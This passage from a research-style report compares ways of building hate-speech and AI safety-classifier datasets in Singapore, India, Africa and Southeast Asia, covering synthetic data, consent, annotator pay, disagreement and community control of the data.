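SGHateCheck also has a far higher share of hateful content than any ordinary forum, at about 71% of its sentences. Its designers wrote each sentence to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. The sentences average about ten words and have no surrounding conversation. HateDay found a large gap between scores on such sentences and on random tweets.

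### Does synthetic data avoid the need for consent?

Rewriting scraped posts makes their authors harder to identify. Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli inspected their rewritten texts by hand and found that nobody could use them to find the originals online. But a rewrite can still contain personal details, and the developer has to copy the original post before rewriting it, so the questions about scraping and permission remain.

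Training text generated from personas is further removed from the original posts. Zhang and colleagues didn't train their filters on any 4chan posts, but they had a language model infer what the writers were like from hundreds of thousands of those posts. Many people would probably object more to this than to having a post labelled.

Even a generator that starts from a list of topics uses slang it learned in training. A model that can write convincing Singlish was probably trained on comments by Singaporeans, few of whom will have agreed to that. The developer avoids scraping a forum by relying on scraping that an AI company has already done. This might still be an improvement, because it doesn't create another collection of identifiable posts that could leak, but calling the resulting dataset consensual would be misleading.

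Text written by people who agreed to this use avoids these problems. SGHateCheck comes closest to this approach. Translators and local experts supplied much of its local content, but language models drafted many of the templates.

### Where synthetic data works best

Synthetic data is most useful for rare categories of harm, such as attacks on disabled or elderly people. However, *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (2024) describes earlier results with synthetic data as mixed. Zhang and colleagues generated texts about six recent subjects of hate, including vaccines, masks and the war in Ukraine. Training on 540 of these texts raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 on a benchmark of the same subjects from 0.610 to 0.767.

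But they already knew which subjects to ask for. A generator can produce a hundred variations on a new slur once it is given the slur's meaning, but the developer still needs local people or recent posts to discover the slur.

Synthetic data also has gaps, which vary with the model that generates it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) warns that generated abuse reflects each model's safety limits and biases. In Zhang and colleagues' project, Claude 3 Haiku produced usable text for 12% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 8B for 99%. A dataset generated by one cautious model could therefore lack the most serious harms, which are often the rare ones the developer wanted.

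Synthetic data is also useful for controlled variations, because real posts rarely come in matched pairs. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes synthetic posts in which each expression appears as often in derogatory posts as in any other class. A filter trained on such data can't use the word "filipino" as a sign of hate. In the study, balanced posts also helped models handle expressions they hadn't seen.

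The same idea can reveal bias against a dialect. *Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (2024) describes a 2021 project in which Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rephrase tweets with features of African American English. If a filter's score rises when only the dialect changes, the dialect is probably the cause. Singaporean researchers could do this with Singlish if speakers checked that both versions in each pair meant the same thing.

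Synthetic texts are also easier to publish, which matters most for test sets, because outsiders need to see the texts to check a developer's claims. GovTech released the chatbot-style rewrites from LionGuard 2's data but kept the full training set private because of users' privacy and copyright. A test set is usually small enough for people to read much or all of it before release. For SGHateCheck, for example, Ng and colleagues threw out 532 of 10,926 sentences after native speakers checked them. Reviewers of rewritten posts could also look for personal details the model had left in.

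## What do paid community members add, and what does it cost?

Developers who pay local people to check machine-written texts can also hire them for larger jobs, which do different things for a dataset:

| Job | Does it replace scraped text? | Does it give members authority over the dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling scraped posts | No | No, because they apply someone else's definitions |
| Writing new examples | Yes | No, because the developer still chooses the topics and the rules |
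| Deciding what counts as harm | No | Yes, if the developer has to follow their decisions |

Annotators have consented to their own work, but they can't consent for the people whose posts they read, so hiring them doesn't settle whether those people agreed to the use of their posts.

### LionGuard's 95 workers

GovTech found the people who checked LionGuard's labels through TicTag, a Singaporean annotation company whose workers do small tasks in a phone app. Three workers labelled each text for S$0.20 per label, so the wages are easy to work out:

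- The trial: 11,997 × 3 × S$0.20 ≈ S$7,200
- The whole dataset: 138,000 × 3 × S$0.20 = S$82,800

Neither figure includes TicTag's fees or GovTech's staff time. According to TicTag, the workers labelled about 80 texts in half an hour. That works out to S$32 an hour and about 22 seconds per text, which is little time to weigh up seven categories of harm.

All three workers agreed on only 52.9% of the texts, so any two of them agreed about 69% of the time, ignoring "I don't know" answers. Foo and Khoo concluded that crowdsourcing has limited use for such subjective judgements, and that well-prompted language models can be more accurate and consistent.

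Part of the evidence is that workers and models agreed 94.1% of the time when each group was unanimous. But the workers were unanimous on about 6,350 texts, and the models were split on nearly half of those. The comparison therefore leaves out 8,665 texts, including every text difficult enough to split the workers or the models.

Even for the clear texts, 94.1% agreement may be only slightly better than marking every text safe. Of the texts in the full dataset on which the models agreed, only 8.4% were unsafe. If the 3,332 remaining texts had the same mix, a person who marked them all safe would have matched the models about 92% of the time.

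Human labels would be most useful for the 38,403 texts the models disagreed on. Three labels for each would cost about S$23,000 in wages. The workers would probably disagree about many of these texts too, so the value of the labels depends on what causes the disagreement.

### Is disagreement a mistake or a difference in experience?

In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues tested whether people disagree only because some are careless or also because of who they are. They had 17,280 Americans each rate 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale, with five people rating each comment. All five gave the same rating for just 15% of the comments. Agreement would be higher for ordinary posts, because the researchers favoured comments that people were likely to dispute.

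The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds of rating a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits they measured constant:

| Rater | Compared with | Odds of calling a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 times |
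| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen toxic content aimed at others | Has not | 0.78 times |

So some of the disagreement is related to people's experience, but the effects are moderate. If someone who has never been a target calls 20% of comments toxic, an otherwise similar person who has been a target would call about 27% toxic. Religion has the largest effect in the table, so flagging more comments isn't a reliable sign of knowing more about abuse.

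Much of the disagreement is also between people in the same group. Kumar and colleagues found that adjusting the cut-off of Jigsaw's Perspective filter for each individual raised its accuracy by 86% on average, while adjusting it for each demographic group raised accuracy by only 22%. One gay annotator can't represent how gay people in general see a comment, so a developer needs several people from each group the filter is meant to protect.

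Language models are a poor substitute for paid community members. Giorgi and colleagues examined 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target trait, such as older annotators judging hate against women. Annotators with the trait labelled posts significantly differently from other annotators in 46% of the combinations. When a model imitated the same annotators, its labels differed significantly in 3.3% of them.

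LionGuard's workers were less diverse than Singapore's population, although Foo and Khoo describe them as reflecting it. The workers were 89% Chinese, 5% Malay and 3% Indian, while about 75% of residents are Chinese and 13% Malay. Almost four in five workers were under 35, and none of the listed age groups went above 54.

About three of the 95 labellers (3%) were Indian. If the work was evenly shared, roughly 9% of the texts had at least one Indian labeller. Hardly any of the people whom "ceca" insults helped decide whether comments containing it were hateful.

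### Uli: labels from people who have faced abuse

Uli is a browser tool that hides abusive posts from its user. The Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech developed it for women and LGBTQ+ people who face abuse online. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how activists and researchers who had encountered or responded to such abuse helped make the tool's training data.

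The team began by holding interviews and focus groups with more than thirty of these activists and researchers, who suggested slurs to search for. It then scraped about 1.3 million tweets using those slurs, accounts known for abuse, and replies to prominent women. Four team members spent three months drafting the labelling rules, and a group of activists and researchers then labelled about 23,000 of the tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

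The annotators changed the definition of harm as they learned to apply it. They worked in pairs on practice batches of 100 posts and discussed their disagreements, which often arose because each had imagined a different recipient. The team therefore split its question about gendered abuse in two, asking whether the post was abusive when aimed at a person of marginalised gender, and whether it was abusive otherwise. For about a quarter of the tweets, at least one annotator answered the two questions differently, and a single question would have made those differences look like mistakes.

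The focus groups also accepted a filter that hides too much, because Uli only affects what its own user sees. That choice doesn't carry over directly to a government-wide guardrail, whose false alarms block other people's text.

Even among these experts, agreement was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.26 for one of the abuse questions in English to 0.72 for explicit or aggressive language in Tamil. How much the annotators disagreed is uncertain because about four in five English posts had only one annotator. Arora and colleagues published each annotator's labels instead of just the majority label, so other developers can decide how to treat the disputed posts.

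A small language model trained on the labels scored an average F1 between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the language and question. It did worst in English, where the annotators also agreed least.

### AfriHate: fifteen languages that crowdwork sites don't cover

For many languages, developers can't hire labellers through the usual crowdwork sites. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) found that Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific had no labellers for the African languages they needed, so they recruited and trained between 3 and 11 native speakers per language, with another native speaker in charge of quality. The recruits labelled tweets in 15 languages as hateful, abusive or neutral.

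Many more people helped find the vocabulary when social media influencers asked their followers to submit abusive words in their own languages through an anonymous form. Local knowledge also showed the limits of lists of abusive words. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a search for it brings up many harmless tweets.

Agreement between the annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. Some scores may be high because an earlier step, in which annotators picked out tweets likely to be hateful or abusive, made the final task easier.

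The best model trained on these labels had an average F1 of 0.78 across the languages, compared with about 0.71 for GPT-4o when it was shown 20 examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current general models may have closed that gap. GPT-4o did much better than the trained model on hateful tweets in Yoruba (an F1 of 0.53, against 0.12), probably because the dataset contained only 150 of them, which is too few to train on well even with good annotators.

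### Asking people to write the examples

For one part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) paid native speakers to write the test prompts instead of scraping them. They hired 50 people from seven Southeast Asian language groups, each of whom first completed a trial of ten texts. The writers came up with 1,338 local topics, such as festivals, laws and taboos. For each topic, they wrote a harmless prompt and a harmful one, in both English and their own language, so that a filter can't tell the two apart by topic alone.

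The prompts were easy for filters to classify. In Southeast Asian languages, Qwen3Guard had an average precision of 0.953 on them, but only 0.459 on another part of the test. For that part, the researchers filled templates with things people shouldn't do in each country, producing requests such as one for an article encouraging the behaviour. Four native speakers then judged each request.

Some of that fall occurs because only 22% of the template prompts are harmful, compared with half of the handwritten ones. The template prompts also needed finer judgement. The annotators marked 52% of them "sensitive", a label for texts that might upset some people or that had no clear majority among annotators. For example, some annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe. The researchers counted "sensitive" prompts as safe when scoring the filters,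 so a filter that flagged them lost points.

People asked to invent harmful messages may make them too plainly harmful, whereas real abusers often hint, joke or try to get round a moderator. A developer could ask writers for borderline cases and have other local people label them without knowing what the writer intended.

Tattle tried to make invented prompts more realistic by choosing writers who knew the harms well. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) follows its project to write 2,000 Hindi prompts for an AI safety test. The 23 contributors included social workers, journalists and psychologists, and many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. They met online for six 90-minute workshops, where small groups discussed a theme and built on each other's prompts. Chandhiramowuli helped run the project, so the study isn't an outside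 assessment.

The workshops give a rough idea of the cost of writing. If all 23 people attended every session and wrote all 2,000 prompts there, they spent 207 hours and produced about ten prompts an hour each. At US$18 an hour, the rate for SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators, that is about US$1.90 per prompt:

| Size of dataset | Estimated writers' pay |
|---|---|
| 1,078 texts, like TWGuard's small training set | US$2,000 |
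| 2,000 texts, like Tattle's Hindi set | US$3,700 |
| 26,207 texts, like LionGuard 2's training set | US$49,000 |

Organising the workshops, agreeing on definitions and checking the texts would all cost extra, and psychologists may reasonably expect more than US$18. Still, a government agency could easily afford a small handwritten training set. But nobody has shown that 1,078 invented texts would train a filter as well as the texts TWGuard used, which people had written for their own reasons.

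A classifier trained on text from very few writers could also learn their favourite phrases, much as it can learn the catchphrase of a prolific forum user. For *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), researchers hired two people for each type of harm, who passed a qualification test and then wrote safe and unsafe queries in Arabic dialects. Testing a classifier on prompts by people who wrote none of its training data would show whether it had learned the writers' phrases.

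Some developers have a model write the prompts and pay people to judge them, which spares people from inventing abuse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used Grok 3 to write about 2,000 prompts for each of ten African languages, partly because other models sometimes refused sensitive topics. Three native speakers from the relevant country labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe. But Grok wrote the prompts in English, and annotators reviewed Google Translate's versions, so the original wording didn't come from local speakers.

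### Donating real messages

Data donation could supply real text with the donor's permission. A person downloads their own posts or messages, removes anything they don't want to share, and gives the rest to a project. Someone who has been harassed could donate threats they received in a private chat, which no forum scraper can reach.

The donor can't consent for the person who sent the threats, though, and a conversation may mention friends who know nothing about the project. Abusers are unlikely to donate their own messages, so their targets would have to donate most of the abusive messages. A project could ask donors to remove names and bystanders' messages, keep the texts private, and use them only to train or test a filter. The sample would still be skewed, since people who fear an abuser may not want to hand over evidence that could identify them.

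### Pay, pressure and exposure

These projects treated their annotators quite differently:

| Project | Pay | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard trial | S$0.20 per label, about S$32 an hour | Warnings, work in batches, freedom to withdraw, mental health resources |
| Kumar and colleagues | US$1 for a task that typically took 13 minutes | Two warnings, only 20 comments per person, few of the worst ones |
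| Uli | An undisclosed amount per post | Freedom to skip posts or leave |
| AfriHate | More than the minimum wage | Freedom to quit, and contact with the researchers |
| SEA-SafeguardBench | US$18 an hour, including the trial task | Freedom to opt out |

The rate in the second row is about US$4.60 an hour, well below the US federal minimum wage of US$7.25. Low pay is exploitative, but good pay can also pressure people who need the money to keep reading slurs long after they want to stop. Under payment per label, anyone who takes a break or thinks carefully earns less. Hourly pay reduces this pressure, and offering harmless texts at the same rate would reduce it further, since annotators could avoid the abuse without losing income.

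Exposure to abuse is a greater concern when a project recruits annotators from the groups being targeted. Arora and Prabhakar (2024), in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection*, report that fatigue was the most prominent reaction to hate speech in Uli's focus groups, and that harassment also caused panic and anxiety. Participants were describing abuse in everyday life rather than annotation work, but annotators from the same group may read the same insults.

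Repeated exposure to abuse may also affect the labels. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who had seen others abused flagged fewer comments because they had become desensitised. Short sessions could therefore protect both the annotators and the quality of their labels. Having people label only the posts on which models disagree would cut LionGuard's workload from about 2,600 hours to 720, though a larger share of those posts might be unpleasant.

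A protection listed in a paper may not help much in practice. Foo and Khoo mention that TicTag made mental health resources available, but not whether anyone used them. Four of Uli's original twenty annotators left before the end, and the dataset paper doesn't say whether distress was one of the reasons.

Another objection is that paid recruits don't represent the community. SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators were all students at a top university, and most of Uli's lived in large cities. Uli's team, however, wanted annotators who knew the abuse rather than a sample that matched the population, and at least a third of them identified with vulnerable religious or caste backgrounds, such as Muslim or Dalit. Choosing annotators for that knowledge is sensible when building a filter, provided the developer doesn't present their labels as the opinion of all Indians.

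### Credit, withdrawal and control over reuse

All of Uli's annotators are named as co-authors except one, who asked to remain anonymous. The published labels carry codes instead of names, so readers can't tell who judged a particular post. The option to remain anonymous is important because a named activist could attract more of the abuse that the project is meant to reduce.

The right to stop working is different from the right to take back finished work. Uli's dataset is public under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change or sell it if they give credit, so an annotator who later objects to a company's use of the data can't recall it. To let contributors withdraw their work, a project has to record who supplied each text or label, keep that record private, and set a deadline for withdrawals before publication.

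Members often have only partial control over the content, too. Tattle's contributors helped choose sex-related crimes as the second subject of the Hindi project, but MLCommons, the industry and academic consortium that funded it, was building a test with twelve fixed categories of harm. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues found that Tattle was still working out what fair reward means beyond a minimum or living wage, what rights contributors should have over their work, and how far Tattle should act as custodian of that work.

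Other recent work mostly offers proposals. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) calls for shared test sets that communities own and no single vendor controls. *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) sets out guidelines for researchers and queer communities building speech datasets together, but the guidelines still need to be tried on a real dataset.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, offers a precedent from speech technology. Under its licence, the organisation is a guardian of its language data, and the benefits must go back to the community. For a safety dataset, a members' group could similarly hold the texts, license them for a named filter and decide on each new request.

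Someone would have to pay for the group's time, and a developer might worry about losing access to data it had funded. A contract could guarantee the use originally agreed while letting the group refuse other uses, such as training a chatbot to write abuse. It should also state whether the developer must retrain its filter when a contributor withdraws.
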